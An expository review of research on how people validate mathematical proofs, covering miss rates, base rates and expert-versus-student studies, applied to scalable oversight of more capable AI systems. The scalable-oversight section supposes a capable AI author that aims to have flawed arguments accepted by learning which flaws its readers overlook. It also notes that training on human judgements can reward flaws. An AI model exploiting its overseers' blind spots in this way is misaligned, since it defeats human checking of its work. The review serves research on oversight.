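# How well people can check arguments written by more capable AI systems

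## What it means to validate an argument, and how reliability is measured

AI systems now write mathematical proofs and other long arguments that many of their readers could not have produced, and someone still has to check them. Researchers in mathematics education use *validation* to mean reading a purported proof to decide whether it establishes its conclusion. The *validator* is whoever makes that judgement, such as a student, journal referee, grader or debate judge. The idea also applies to arguments outside mathematics, such as a chatbot's case for one answer to an exam question. A *capability gap* is the difference in ability between an argument's author and a less capable validator. Nearly all experiments on validation involve small gaps, although the worry in AI safety is about large ones.

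The term "validation" comes from the mathematics educators Annie and John Selden. *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts* (Selden and Selden, 2003) describes a process that is often much longer and more complex than the written proof. The reader asks and answers questions, recalls definitions and theorems, and builds small extra proofs to fill in what the author left out, sometimes without noticing. *Proof, Validation, and Trains of Thought* (Selden and Selden, 2000) gives the example of a proof about every number x that contains the words "Let x be a number". For the proof to cover every number, x must not have appeared earlier or depend on anything that did. Most mathematicians would notice a violation, though few would explicitly ask themselves "is x arbitrary?" The Seldens also conjectured that some mathematicians stop checking only once they have gone through the whole proof in one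 unbroken train of thought, because errors can be in a single line or spread across the whole text. They proposed interviews to test this.

### Understanding, conviction and truth

People also read proofs for purposes other than validation, and success at those can be mistaken for validation. A student working through a textbook, for example, wants to understand the proof. Inglis and Alcock, in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, point out that such a reader assumes the proof is valid, at least at first, because of who wrote it or where it appeared. The student may be able to explain every idea in the proof without ever having asked whether it is valid.

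Being convinced by an argument is also different from validating it. Weber (2008), in *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, describes a common view among philosophers and mathematicians that a proof is an argument that convinces a mathematician who knows the subject. But people become convinced for many reasons. Weber cites Hanna's suggestion that an author's reputation may influence whether mathematicians accept a proof, and a review chapter by Stylianides, Stylianides and Weber, in *Research on the teaching and learning of proof*, finds that students and teachers often take a few confirming examples as proof of a general claim. Readers convinced in these ways may well believe something true, but they have not validated the argument.

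An argument can be invalid even when its conclusion is true. The Seldens' 2003 study used four student-written arguments for one true theorem, and three of them fail to prove it. A grader who checked only whether the theorem was true would have passed all four. Tests that grade an AI model only on its final answer have the same weakness. *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (2025) instead uses 200 problems that require a proof, and provides a scheme for sorting faulty proofs into more than ten kinds of failure.

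A judge can reach the correct verdict without a valid reason. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) complain in *FindTheFlaws* that research on AI oversight mostly counts whether judges reject flawed solutions, and seldom checks whether they found the actual flaw. Weber recounts an experiment in which six of thirteen mathematics students rejected a flawed proof, but only two of them did so for a legitimate mathematical reason. A simple tally of verdicts would count the other four as successes, though there is little reason to expect them to catch the next flaw. Even a sound written argument need not show how the model that wrote it reached its answer, since a model may rely on patterns that it cannot put into words.

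### A gap in a three-line proof

Here is a short proof that if 6 divides the square of a whole number n, then 6 divides n itself. ("Divides" means "goes into without remainder".)

1. Suppose that 6 divides n².
2. Since n² = n × n, 6 divides the product n × n.
3. Therefore 6 divides n.

The claim is true, and whenever line 1 holds, so do lines 2 and 3. But the argument fails as it stands because it doesn't justify the step from line 2 to line 3. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin used the word *warrant* for the reason, often unstated, why a line follows from those before it. Inglis and Alcock say that at each step a reader must notice that a warrant is needed, work out which one the author had in mind, and judge whether it is mathematically valid.

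The move from line 1 to line 2 needs only the meaning of "squared". The move to line 3 needs more, which a reader may not notice if the lines flow smoothly. The natural justification is a principle that holds for primes but not for all numbers, that a number which divides a product must divide one of the factors. It probably sounds familiar because it holds for primes, but 6 divides 4 × 9 = 36 and divides neither 4 nor 9. If 4 replaces 6 throughout, the proof reads just as smoothly, but its claim becomes false, because 4 divides 2² but not 2.

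A better warrant is that 6 is 2 × 3 and both of those are prime, so 2 and 3 must each divide n, and any number that both divide is a multiple of 6. A generous validator might suppose that the author had this in mind and accept the proof, while a strict one would send it back. The proof as written doesn't show which of them is right about the author. Validators may be more generous when the author is plainly a stronger mathematician than they are, because a missing step then looks like one the author found too obvious to write down.

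Trying examples does not help much here either. Weber observed research mathematicians using examples, along with formal reasoning, to judge whether a step held. But a reader who tests this claim on 6, 12, 18 and so on will confirm it every time without testing the warrant.

Some proofs are faulty even though every step is valid, because they prove the wrong statement. For example, someone trying to prove "if 6 divides n², then 6 divides n" might start from "6 divides n" and correctly derive "6 divides n²", which proves the converse. Stylianides and colleagues report that mathematics students frequently accept arguments like this and frequently fail to work out warrants. Both kinds of faulty proof can look as tidy as a sound one. Layout, notation, fluency and length are *surface features*, properties of a text that have no bearing on whether its logic holds.

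### Miss rates, false rejections and base rates

A validator's *miss rate*, m, is the share of flawed arguments they accept, and their *false rejection rate*, f, is the share of sound arguments they reject. The two rates can vary independently, but a validator who becomes stricter usually lowers m and raises f.

To measure either rate, an experimenter needs an answer key. The experimenter can get one by deliberately putting a flaw, called a *planted error*, into a text, by asking specialists, or by having someone turn the argument into a *formal proof*, written in a language such as Lean, so that a small program can check every step. Ordinary proofs do not always have an undisputed key. Inglis and Alcock declined to score their participants' verdicts as right or wrong, because even mathematicians could disagree about whether some of the proofs were valid. They thought such disputes could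 arise because some readers had missed a problem that others spotted, or because mathematicians do not all share one standard for how much a proof may leave unsaid. Only the first is an error in the ordinary sense. Researchers can measure *agreement between graders*, meaning how often independent validators give the same text the same verdict, without a key. However, high agreement does not show that the verdicts are correct, because graders may overlook the same flaw.

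Suppose the key is good and both rates are known. How far should anyone trust an argument that this validator has accepted? That depends on a third quantity, which has nothing to do with the validator's skill. The *base rate*, p, is the share of sound arguments among all those that come in for checking. Sound arguments that pass make up p(1 − f) of the total, and flawed arguments that pass make up (1 − p)m. So the share of accepted arguments that are sound is

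p(1 − f) / [p(1 − f) + (1 − p)m].

A hypothetical validator misses 20% of flawed arguments, wrongly rejects 10% of sound ones, and checks two batches of 1,000 arguments.

| | Batch with 80% sound | Batch with 5% sound |
|---|---|---|
| Sound arguments | 800 | 50 |
| Sound arguments accepted | 720 | 45 |
| Flawed arguments | 200 | 950 |
| Flawed arguments accepted | 40 | 190 |
| Share of accepted arguments that are sound | 95% | 19% |

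In one batch, acceptance is a fairly reliable sign that an argument is correct, but in the other, four out of five accepted arguments are wrong, even though the validator is equally careful with both.

Acceptance multiplies the odds that an argument is sound by (1 − f)/m, which for this validator is 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. Odds of 4 to 1 become 18 to 1, but odds of 1 to 19 become only 4.5 to 19, so an accepted argument is still probably flawed. A validator who performs at chance accepts sound and flawed arguments equally often, so the multiplier is 1 and the verdict carries no information.

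When sound arguments are rare, the share of accepted arguments that are sound depends almost entirely on the miss rate, which is how often the validator accepts an unsound argument. In the second batch, that share would rise only from 19% to 21% if the validator accepted every sound argument. Raising it to 95% would require cutting the miss rate from 20% to about 0.25%.

Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct, doesn't show any of this. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, point out that valid AI-generated solutions to hard research problems are rare, so a checker that rejects everything can score very well. In the second batch, someone who rejected all 1,000 arguments unread would be right 95% of the time, against 80.5% for the validator who checked them. When most arguments are good, accepting everything unread also gives high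 accuracy. The judges in *Confirmation bias* (2025), for instance, see the output of an AI system that they know is usually right. With a base rate of 80%, accepting everything gives 80% accuracy. Nie and colleagues prefer to count the candidates that an expert must read for each valid one found, after an AI verifier has filtered them. This is the reciprocal of the formula above, and for the second batch it is about five.

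The formula treats m and f as fixed, which is not quite right. Harder problems probably both lower the base rate and make flaws harder to see. Repeated submissions also raise the chance that a flawed argument is accepted. If an author keeps revising and resubmitting a flawed argument, and each reading independently has a 20% chance of missing the flaw, there is about a two-in-three chance that at least one of five versions gets through.

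### Scalable oversight and its stand-ins for a stronger author

*Scalable oversight* is the search for ways people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) seeks supervision that stays reliable after models reach roughly human-level performance, even when a model is trying to mislead its supervisors. Developers already train models on human judgements of their output. If the person giving those judgements accepts a flawed argument, training rewards the flaw, and when the miss rate is high, the model learns which flaws people accept. The proposed remedies mostly try to help the validator judge correctly. In *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge. An *AI critic* lists suspected errors for someone else to confirm. Such a method is useful if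 it lowers the miss rate without a matching rise in false rejections, and how low the miss rate must go depends on how often the supervised system is right. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) models oversight as a game between unequal players, in which the chance of success depends on the capabilities of both the overseer and the system being overseen.

This has been hard to test because, as Bowman and colleagues wrote in 2022, no AI system then broadly exceeded human abilities. Experimenters therefore had to use weaker validators. Their design follows a proposal by Cotra known as *sandwiching*. The researchers choose a task at which the model does better than non-experts but worse than experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help. Experts take part only at the end, when they grade the result.

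The simplest handicap is a lack of expertise. Bowman and colleagues gave people multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark drawn largely from practice tests for school, university and professional exams, many of which need specialised knowledge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had non-experts judge debates between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The debates were about scientific and technological developments that few members of the public know about.

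Other experiments limit time. In their second task, Bowman and colleagues asked questions about a story of roughly 5,000 words and allowed five minutes, although the story takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. Others hide information, as in the earlier debate studies that Carro and colleagues discuss, where the debaters could consult a source text that the judge could not see. Carro and colleagues avoided this approach because it reduces capability to a single factor. They relied instead on benchmark scores to show that their debater was stronger than their AI judges, and they concede that this measure is also limited.

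Each handicap leaves the validator much better placed than someone facing a far more capable author. Another 25 minutes would fix the shortage of time, and a judge who cannot see the source text would understand it if given a copy. Recchia and colleagues warn that success under artificially limited information may not carry over to harder, more realistic problems. Lack of expertise comes closest to a real capability gap, but the gap can be small. Bowman and colleagues recruited five people for each task, and in both groups one person working without the model did far better than the other four (84% against 57% on MMLU, 89% against 49% on the stories) and also beat the model. The researchers excluded both people from the results, which was reasonable given what they wanted to test. But because choosing a different person can remove this gap, it is not much like the one that worries people.

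A far more capable author might rely on ideas that the validator could not master in any amount of time, or make kinds of mistakes that no experimenter would think to plant. If it also aimed to have its arguments accepted, it could learn which flaws its readers overlook. Greater ability could equally make validation easier, since a strong author can spell out every warrant at whatever level the reader needs. In some early cases in mathematics, people can still check a strong author's work. Nie and colleagues describe AI-assisted proofs of three open conjectures in the Langlands programme, a central area of modern number theory, which human experts then confirmed. But those experts could follow the proofs. Sandwiching also depends on such experts, because someone has to judge whether the non-experts were right. If the author were more capable than every human specialist, nobody could make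 that judgment by reading alone.

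## Undergraduates judging short student-written proofs

In the simplest case, students judge arguments by other students, so there is almost no capability gap. Selden and Selden interviewed eight undergraduates for about an hour each. Four were majoring in mathematics and four were training to teach it in secondary schools, and all were four or five weeks into a course on writing proofs. They judged four arguments for the theorem that, for any positive whole number n, if n² is a multiple of 3, then so is n. Students on the same course in an earlier year had written the arguments for a take-home test.

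Each student first tried to prove the theorem using a short fact sheet, and only two succeeded. The other six then had to judge a proof that they had just failed to write, which is a small version of the problem that AI-written proofs pose.

### The four arguments

Only one of the four is a proof. It starts from the assumption that n is not a multiple of 3, so n is either 3k + 1 or 3k + 2 for some whole number k. Squaring gives 3(3k² + 2k) + 1 in the first case and 3(3k² + 4k + 1) + 1 in the second. Both are one more than a multiple of 3, so n² is not a multiple of 3 either.

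Another argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Let n² be a multiple of 3.
2. Then n = 3m for some positive whole number m.
3. So n² = (3m)² = 9m² = 3(3m²).
4. This is 3m times 3m, so m is a multiple of 3.

The error is in line 2, which states that n = 3m when only n² = 3m follows from line 1. This assumes that n is a multiple of 3, which is what the theorem is meant to prove. The algebra in line 3 is correct, so someone who checks only the algebra will miss the error. But line 3 shows that n² is a multiple of 3 whenever n is, which is the converse of the theorem. Line 4 also draws a conclusion about the wrong quantity; the author probably meant n².

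In a third argument, the student writes n² = 3x, rewrites it as n × n = 3x, and concludes that 3 divides n. The earlier example about 6 has the same gap, but here the step can be justified because 3 is prime. The Seldens reject the argument because filling the gap would amount to proving the theorem. In the last argument, the student treats odd and even values of n² separately for no good reason. The student also represents an odd number as 3n + 1, uses n for two different numbers in one equation, and never justifies the conclusion.

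### First and final verdicts

| Argument | First verdicts (right / wrong / unsure) | Final verdicts (right / wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound proof | 5 / 0 / 3 | 8 / 0 |
| Proves the converse | 2 / 4 / 2 | 7 / 1 |
| Gap before the conclusion | 4 / 1 / 3 | 6 / 2 |
| Odd and even cases | 4 / 3 / 1 | 5 / 3 |
| All four | 15 / 8 / 9 | 26 / 6 |

The Seldens describe the students' first verdicts as no better than chance, and several later papers repeat the phrase. That seems a little harsh, because someone tossing a coin would get about 16 of the 32 right but would never be unsure. When the students committed to a verdict, they were right 15 times out of 23. They accepted the sound proof five times out of eight and the flawed arguments eight times out of 24, so a student's acceptance roughly doubled the odds that an argument was sound.

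The students' judgments later improved, but they improved less at catching flawed arguments, which matters most for oversight. Correct verdicts rose from 15 to 26, while the number of flawed arguments accepted fell only from eight to six, lowering the miss rate from 33% to 25%. Most of the gain came from students who had been unsure and then reached the correct verdict. The interviewer stopped accepting "unsure" at the very end, but by then only two such answers were left.

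The cause of the gain is less clear. The interviewer, who also taught the course, never told the students whether an argument was a proof, but she asked questions, helped them correct small mistakes and encouraged them to continue. One student at first thought the converse argument was a proof. After some discussion, she was silent for half a minute and then changed her mind. When the interviewer asked where m had come from, the student went back to line 2 and saw that the argument had started in the wrong place.

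The Seldens attribute most of the improvement to exchanges like this, but the timing allows other explanations. Correct verdicts rose from 15 to 18 while the students were first reading and discussing each argument. The biggest rise, from 18 to 23, came between the end of that first reading and the start of the second, by which time the students had seen all four arguments. Comparing the arguments, or having longer to think, may have helped as much as any question did. The study had no second group that reread the arguments alone, so nobody can separate these effects.

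### What the students checked

The students gave good answers when asked how they read a proof, and the Seldens write that they "talk a good line". The students said they read slowly and more than once, checked the computations and made sure that each step followed. Several said they would try an example, but few did so during the interviews.

The students' actual comments were mostly about details. In the odd-and-even argument, five students objected to notation such as n² = 9n², and most spent a long time trying to understand the faulty line about odd numbers. Hardly anyone seemed to notice that this line was irrelevant, since that half of the argument ends by restating its own assumption. One student accepted the argument after working on it for 15 minutes, objecting only to a minor point of notation.

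The only two students who said that the converse argument proved the converse were the two who had proved the theorem themselves. This fits the idea that being able to write a proof helps a person judge one, but it is only two people. One of them also misread the odd-and-even argument, apparently because she saw in it a false start she had made herself.

Students also relied on whether an argument made sense to them. One correctly rejected the argument with the gap because she did not understand its reasoning, but wrongly accepted the converse argument because it was the easiest to understand. Using this test on fluent text is worrying because a writer can make a bad argument easy to follow.

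The interviews alone are weak evidence that surface features drive verdicts, because people do not say everything they notice and the notational errors were real errors. Martin and Harel's 1989 study of trainee primary-school teachers, which Weber summarises, is better evidence. The trainees would accept flawed arguments set out in the traditional two columns but reject valid proofs written as paragraphs. Inglis and Alcock cite a study in which school students expected teachers to give the best marks to algebraic arguments, even nonsensical ones. In Inglis and Alcock's own eye-tracking study, undergraduates spent a larger share of their reading time on formulae than mathematicians did.

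### Rejecting a proof for the wrong reason

In Alcock and Weber's (2005) experiment, mentioned earlier, six of thirteen students rejected a flawed proof, but only two for a legitimate reason. The proof was in real analysis, the theory that underlies calculus. In *e-Proofs*, Alcock and Wilkinson describe its invalid warrant as fairly straightforward.

An argument with this kind of mistake might show that the terms of a sequence keep increasing and conclude that they grow without limit. The unstated warrant is that every increasing sequence grows without limit. This is false, because the sequence 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on keeps increasing but never reaches 1. A reader who never asks how the conclusion follows has no reason to look for a counterexample.

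Alcock and Wilkinson describe a study by Weber of 28 undergraduates who had completed a course on proof. The students rarely spent more than two minutes judging a proof, and were often willing to give a verdict while admitting that they did not fully understand the argument. Some seemed to think that the proof's author was responsible for spelling out every detail. They may therefore have blamed their confusion on the presentation when it might have been a sign that a step was false.

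### Larger groups of students

Eight students from one class are too few to give a reliable error rate. They were the entire intake of a compulsory course, so they were not self-selected, but they all had the same teacher, who also interviewed them. The obvious check is whether other students, judging alone, do any better.

They seem to do worse. Inglis and Alcock showed the same four arguments to 18 first-year students at Loughborough University in England, who had done well in mathematics at school and had taken two semesters of proof-based calculus and linear algebra. The students read the arguments on a screen, with no interviewer in the room, and had to answer "valid" or "invalid". Eleven of the 18 accepted the converse argument, the same number as accepted the sound proof.

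The students also read two new arguments, one of which was a supposed proof that infinitely many primes leave remainder 1 when divided by 4. It relies on the false claim that any number leaving remainder 1 has a prime factor that also leaves remainder 1. For example, 21 leaves remainder 1, but its prime factors, 3 and 7, both leave remainder 3. Eight of the 18 students accepted the argument. Inglis and Alcock identify clear mistakes in three of their six arguments, and the students accepted those three in 28 of 54 verdicts, a miss rate of 52%.

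Sommerhoff and Ufer (2019), in *Acceptance criteria for validating mathematical proofs used by school students, university students*, tested more people, giving a questionnaire to 66 first- and second-year university mathematics students and 114 school leavers about to start a mathematics degree. Everyone judged one sound proof and three flawed arguments for a statement in elementary number theory, and could explain each verdict. The table gives the share of each group who judged correctly, and the share whose written reason matched the flaw.

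| Argument | University: correct | University: matching reason | School leavers: correct | School leavers: matching reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 82% | – | 83% | – |
| Uses an incorrect warrant | 47% | 30% | 57% | 51% |
| Assumes its conclusion | 24% | 9% | 42% | 19% |
| Only gives examples | 85% | 62% | 86% | 64% |

The university students failed to reject the three flawed arguments 48% of the time, on average. The true miss rate is somewhat lower because "don't know" was one of the options. The low figures for matching reasons may partly reflect the many students who wrote no reason. But of the 19 university students who did explain their verdict on the circular argument, only six identified the circularity.

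These results suggest that the Seldens' small study did not exaggerate the problem, since its miss rate of 25% to 33% is the lowest of the three. The same kinds of flaws were also hard to see in the larger studies. Every line of a circular argument can follow from the one before, as can most lines in a proof of the converse. To catch either flaw, the reader has to stop checking individual lines and ask what the argument was entitled to assume.

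Most of the students rejected the argument that consisted only of examples. Inglis and Alcock report a similar finding by Weber, that few successful undergraduates thought examples could make a valid proof but many accepted invalid deductive arguments. The earlier point about people taking a few confirming cases as proof therefore applies less to mathematics students, whose main difficulty is with arguments that have the form of a proof.

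If Sommerhoff and Ufer's figures held for a batch in which 80% of arguments were sound, a university student's acceptance of an argument would raise the chance that it was sound from 80% to about 87%, a small gain for the effort of reading it. This calculation gives the three kinds of flaw equal weight. The gain would be smaller if most of the flawed arguments were circular.

### Whether training helps

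The university students in Sommerhoff and Ufer's study did not differ significantly from the school leavers in how often they judged proofs correctly. This comparison is not a clean test of whether university teaching helps, because the university students had signed up for a voluntary course on proving, possibly because they found proofs difficult.

The best-known training method is self-explanation, in which students learn to explain to themselves why each line of a proof is there and how it connects to earlier lines. Hodds, Alcock and Inglis (2014) found that students with this training did better on a proof comprehension test than those without it, but the test did not measure how well they could judge whether a proof was valid. The training might well help with that too, since explaining why a line follows is close to working out the principle that justifies it. It could also make students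 better at inventing justifications for steps that have none. A test that included both valid and flawed proofs, and counted missed errors and false rejections separately, would distinguish these two effects.

The Seldens recommend practising on real student arguments. Textbook exercises in finding errors usually contain one planted error, and real arguments are messier. The Seldens also want students to learn to compare the start and end of an argument with the theorem, which takes little understanding of the mathematics in between. That ought to help students notice when an argument proves the converse of the theorem, though the Seldens did not test this.

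Another approach is to change the text. Inglis and Alcock suggest stating more of the warrants, so that readers only have to evaluate them and don't have to work out what they are. They warn that a reader with nothing left to infer may stop thinking about the argument. An AI author could supply as much of this detail as anyone asked for, so it would be useful to know how much best helps readers check a proof.

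*ChatGPT and AI Enhancing Undergrad Math* describes university courses in which Kawski has had students look for errors in AI-written proofs since February 2023. Students had been reluctant to criticise classmates, often saying that they did not want to hurt anyone's feelings, but were much more willing to criticise ChatGPT. Many of its mistakes resembled their own, such as confusing necessary and sufficient conditions or leaving out cases. The paper is a progress report and gives no detection rates, so it is evidence that students look for errors more readily in AI-written proofs, but not that they find more of them. Suitable errors were also becoming harder to obtain, because ChatGPT could already solve many of the standard textbook exercises at this level. One of Kawski's recent examples of a false proof was for a false statement.

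## Research mathematicians judging short proofs

Research mathematicians almost never accept the flawed arguments that mislead students, but they reject a sound proof about as often as students do. Inglis and Alcock asked 18 undergraduates and 12 research-active mathematicians at the same university to judge the same six arguments. The first four came from the Seldens' study. Inglis and Alcock told both groups that students had written those four and that the other two were submissions to a popular mathematics journal. There was no time limit, and participants rated their certainty in each verdict.

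One of the supposed journal submissions is an argument that the integral of 1/x is ln x plus a constant. The usual rule for integrating x^k gives x^(k+1)/(k+1) plus a constant, which fails at k = −1 because it divides by zero. The argument instead takes the limit as k approaches −1.

1. Adjust the constant so that the integral of x^k is y + c, where y = (x^(k+1) − 1)/(k + 1).
2. Write n for 1/(k + 1). Rearranging gives x = (1 + y/n)^n.
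3. As k approaches −1, n grows without limit, and (1 + y/n)^n approaches e^y.
4. So y approaches ln x, and the integral of 1/x is ln x + c.

The conclusion is true and the idea works. But line 3 applies a fact about a fixed y to a y that changes with n, and line 4 assumes that the limit of the integrals equals the integral of the limit. Both steps can be justified, but the argument doesn't justify either.

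| Argument | Mathematicians (valid / invalid) | Students (valid / invalid) |
|---|---|---|
| Odd and even cases | 0 / 12 | 9 / 9 |
| Proves the converse | 0 / 12 | 11 / 7 |
| Infinitely many primes | 0 / 12 | 8 / 10 |
| Sound proof | 7 / 5 | 11 / 7 |
| Gap before the conclusion | 5 / 7 | 4 / 14 |
| Integral of 1/x | 6 / 6 | 11 / 7 |

The first three arguments contain clear mistakes, and every mathematician rejected all of them. Weber had already shown these arguments to eight mathematicians at a regional university in the southern United States, who also rejected all three. The two groups gave 60 verdicts in total, all correct. If the verdicts were independent, the true miss rate would very probably be below 5%. But they cover only three arguments, so they are weak evidence about other kinds of flaw.

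The mathematicians were less accurate on the sound proof. Five of Inglis and Alcock's 12 mathematicians and one of Weber's eight rejected it, a false rejection rate of 30%. The students' rate was 39%, so the mathematicians' advantage was almost entirely in their miss rate. Even if their true miss rate were 5%, a mathematician's acceptance would multiply the odds that an argument is sound by 14, compared with about 1.2 for a student's acceptance.

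The two groups did not differ significantly in total reading time, so reading for longer probably does not explain the mathematicians' success.

### Where readers looked

Inglis and Alcock used cameras hidden in the screen to record where each reader looked. Earlier researchers had mostly asked people to think aloud or to describe how they read, but thinking aloud may change how a person reads, and people may not know how they read. Inglis and Alcock assumed that people mostly attend to what they are looking at. This is reasonable for a demanding text, though a reader can stare at one line while thinking about another.

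Students spent 55% of their reading time on formulae and mathematicians 45%. The shares differed because mathematicians spent longer on the words. Both groups spent about the same total time on formulae, roughly six minutes over the six arguments, though students' eyes rested on them for longer at a time (433 milliseconds against 343). Since the words carry most of the logical connections ("suppose", "therefore", "for all"), Inglis and Alcock suggest that the students spent less time on the logic.

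Mathematicians also moved between lines more often, on average 79 times per proof against 53 for students. Nearly all of the difference came from movements between neighbouring lines, which Inglis and Alcock interpret as a search for warrants. In the three-line proof about 6, for example, a reader has to work out what connects lines 2 and 3, which probably means looking back and forth.

They tested this interpretation on the argument about primes. They judged that six of its eight steps from one line to the next needed a warrant and two did not. A step that only introduces a definition, for instance, needs none. They then counted how often each reader went from a line to the one above and back. Mathematicians did this 14.9 more times at steps that needed a warrant than at steps that did not, and students did so 5.0 more times.

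This is weaker evidence than it looks. If the counts are totals, as they seem to be, the six steps would get more of these movements than the two even if nobody was looking for warrants, and a group that went back more often to every step would show a bigger difference. A count per step would have been a fairer test.

The movements also don't match the mistake that readers had to find. The argument fails at a single line, which makes a false claim about prime factors. The number 9 is a counterexample, and a reader can see that without looking at the line above. The mathematicians may have caught the mistake because they knew more about prime numbers, or because they were quicker to doubt a general claim.

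Eye movements cannot show why a reader went back, or whether the reader found anything. A student who has forgotten what a symbol means makes the same movement as a mathematician looking for a missing principle. So it is unclear whether students could improve by copying how mathematicians read. Inglis and Alcock warn that experts' strategies may depend on knowledge that novices lack.

### How mathematicians settle a doubtful step

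Weber's study shows more of the mathematicians' reasoning, because he asked all eight to think aloud. They judged the Seldens' four arguments and up to four harder ones, including the flawed argument about primes. All the arguments were in number theory. None of the mathematicians did research in that field, though it played a significant role in the work of three.

The mathematicians read a total of 225 statements whose validity they could reasonably judge. They accepted 122 immediately and without comment, rejected 20, and could not decide about six. The table shows how they came to accept the other 77.

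| What the mathematician did | Statements |
|---|---|
| Reasoned informally from the properties of the objects | 33 |
| Constructed a short proof | 15 |
| Saw from one example why the statement holds in general | 7 |
| Looked for a counterexample and found none | 6 |
| Noticed a pattern in several examples | 4 |
| Checked a single example | 2 |
| Something else | 10 |

Even when the mathematicians stopped to think about a step, they proved it only about one time in five. In 12 cases they accepted a general statement from examples alone. One mathematician needed to know that a square number never leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4. They squared 5, 6, 7 and 8, saw the remainders 1, 0, 1 and 0, tried 24 as well, and moved on. Another mathematician proved the important case, odd numbers, in one line: (2k + 1)² = 4(k² + k) + 1, which leaves remainder 1.

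Weber suggests that the mathematicians may have seen how to turn their informal reasoning into a proof and not bothered to do it, or that they may have wanted only a high degree of confidence before reading on. The first explanation seems plausible for the seven cases in which an example revealed a general reason, but less so for the two in which someone checked a single example.

None of this led them to accept a clearly flawed argument, but the flaws were easy to expose by testing examples. The false claim about prime factors already fails at 9. Other false claims hold for many more cases. For example, n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 to 39, but not for 40, so a mathematician who tried five small values would find nothing wrong. Checking by example therefore works best against mistakes that show up in small cases. A very capable author's mistakes might not, especially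 if the author had already tested those cases.

Weber's mathematicians could also say that they didn't know, which Inglis and Alcock's could not. One of the harder arguments was a valid proof, adapted from a published one, about odd *perfect numbers* (numbers that equal the sum of their smaller divisors). Four of the eight mathematicians accepted it. The other four could not tell whether a particular statement was justified. Three of them gave no verdict, and one called the proof "probably valid". In an oversight procedure, a validator who stops at this point is much more useful than one who guesses, because someone can then ask the author to explain the step.

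Experts may be either stricter or more trusting than usual when they judge proofs outside their own field. One mathematician who worked in analysis said they had to check every step in number theory because they could not trust their intuition. Another said that if a published proof came from a field they did not know, they would probably "just believe it".

### Zooming in and zooming out

Most of this reasoning concerns single steps, but mathematicians say they also judge proofs as wholes. In *Why and how mathematicians read proofs*, Weber and Mejia-Ramos (2011) interviewed nine successful researchers at a large US university. They identified three strategies from these interviews, Weber's earlier study, and the literature on the philosophy of mathematics. A reader can rely on mathematicians who have already checked the proof, and two of the nine said they generally assumed published proofs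 were correct. A reader who *zooms in* goes through the proof line by line and fills in the gaps. A reader who *zooms out* groups the lines into a few large moves and asks whether those moves would establish the theorem.

Weber and Mejia-Ramos argue for zooming out partly because checking each line cannot explain how confident mathematicians are in long proofs. If a proof has 100 steps and a reader is 99% sure of each, the reader should be only about 37% sure that all of them hold, because the chances multiply. They also cite estimates that half of published proofs contain logical errors, although most published theorems are true. If those estimates are roughly right, confidence in the theorems has to come from something other than checking each line.

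One interviewee said they did not always check every step, even as a referee. They looked for the main idea, and if it worked, they expected the details probably would too. This may well be a good way to judge whether a theorem is true, but it doesn't validate the proof. It assumes that authors who have the right idea can usually carry it out. Mathematicians have learned how far that holds for human authors, but an AI system might combine a convincing outline with a bad detail more often than a person would.

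Researchers have long disagreed about whether mathematicians look over a whole proof before checking its details. Seven of the eight mathematicians Weber studied identified the structure of an argument, such as a proof by contradiction, before they checked its lines. Several also said they read quickly through a whole proof before going back for the details. Inglis and Alcock recorded readers' eye movements and found no sign of that first quick reading. On average, mathematicians first looked at the last line of a proof only after half of their reading time had passed, and students only after two thirds. One mathematician said afterwards that she usually scanned a proof first, but her recorded eye movements did not match that description.

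Weber and Mejía-Ramos (2013) reanalysed the recordings and argued that averages had hidden frequent skimming. They treated an early look at the last line as a sign of skimming. Inglis and Alcock replied in *Skimming* that a single early look may be only a blink or a head movement. One mathematician's eyes landed on the last line of the calculus argument after 0.6% of the reading time but did not return there until 51%. Inglis and Alcock judged that nobody finished a first read of that argument in much less than 30% of their reading time.

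Both sides agreed that longer texts might give a different result. Inglis and Alcock (2018), in *Watching Mathematicians Read Mathematics*, therefore recorded ten mathematicians reading research papers of their own choosing. The papers were 4 to 53 pages long, and the readings took 17 to 65 minutes. None of the ten readings was a skim, which the researchers defined as a reading in which the reader's attention reached the last third of the paper during the first third of the time. In an earlier survey by Mejía-Ramos and Weber, 92% of mathematicians had said they commonly skimmed a proof in a respected journal before reading it line by line.

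This seems fairly strong evidence against a quick first pass, at least when readers know they are being recorded. It is much weaker evidence against zooming out in general, because a reader can think about a proof's structure while looking at one line. The ten mathematicians were also reading to summarise a paper, not to check it. Inglis and Alcock allow that mathematicians might call the whole hour a skim and read line by line later, if at all. Either way, a checking procedure based on experts' accounts of how they read could rely on an inaccurate description.

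### Different standards or missed errors

The mathematicians agreed about the clear mistakes and split over everything else, which could reflect either differing standards or missed errors.

Weber's interviews mostly explain why mathematicians disagreed about the argument with a gap. All eight noticed that a standard theorem about primes would fill the gap, but they did not know whether the student was allowed to use it. One rejected the argument, reasoning that the exercise would be silly if the class had already proved the theorem. In the end, five rejected the argument, two accepted it, and one said that the answer depended on what the student knew.

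Some objections to the sound proof were about style. The one mathematician in Weber's study who rejected it disliked the awkward wording of its first three lines. One of Inglis and Alcock's mathematicians said the proof had most of the ingredients but in the wrong order. Both mathematicians were probably grading a student's work, which is a different task from deciding whether an argument establishes its conclusion.

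The judgments of the calculus argument are harder to interpret. One mathematician objected that it doesn't define e^y or the logarithm. The definition matters because textbooks often define the logarithm as the integral of 1/x, which would leave nothing to prove. Another thought the argument was probably valid but had many assumptions "hidden under the hood". It isn't clear whether the six who accepted it noticed these assumptions and thought them harmless, or missed them.

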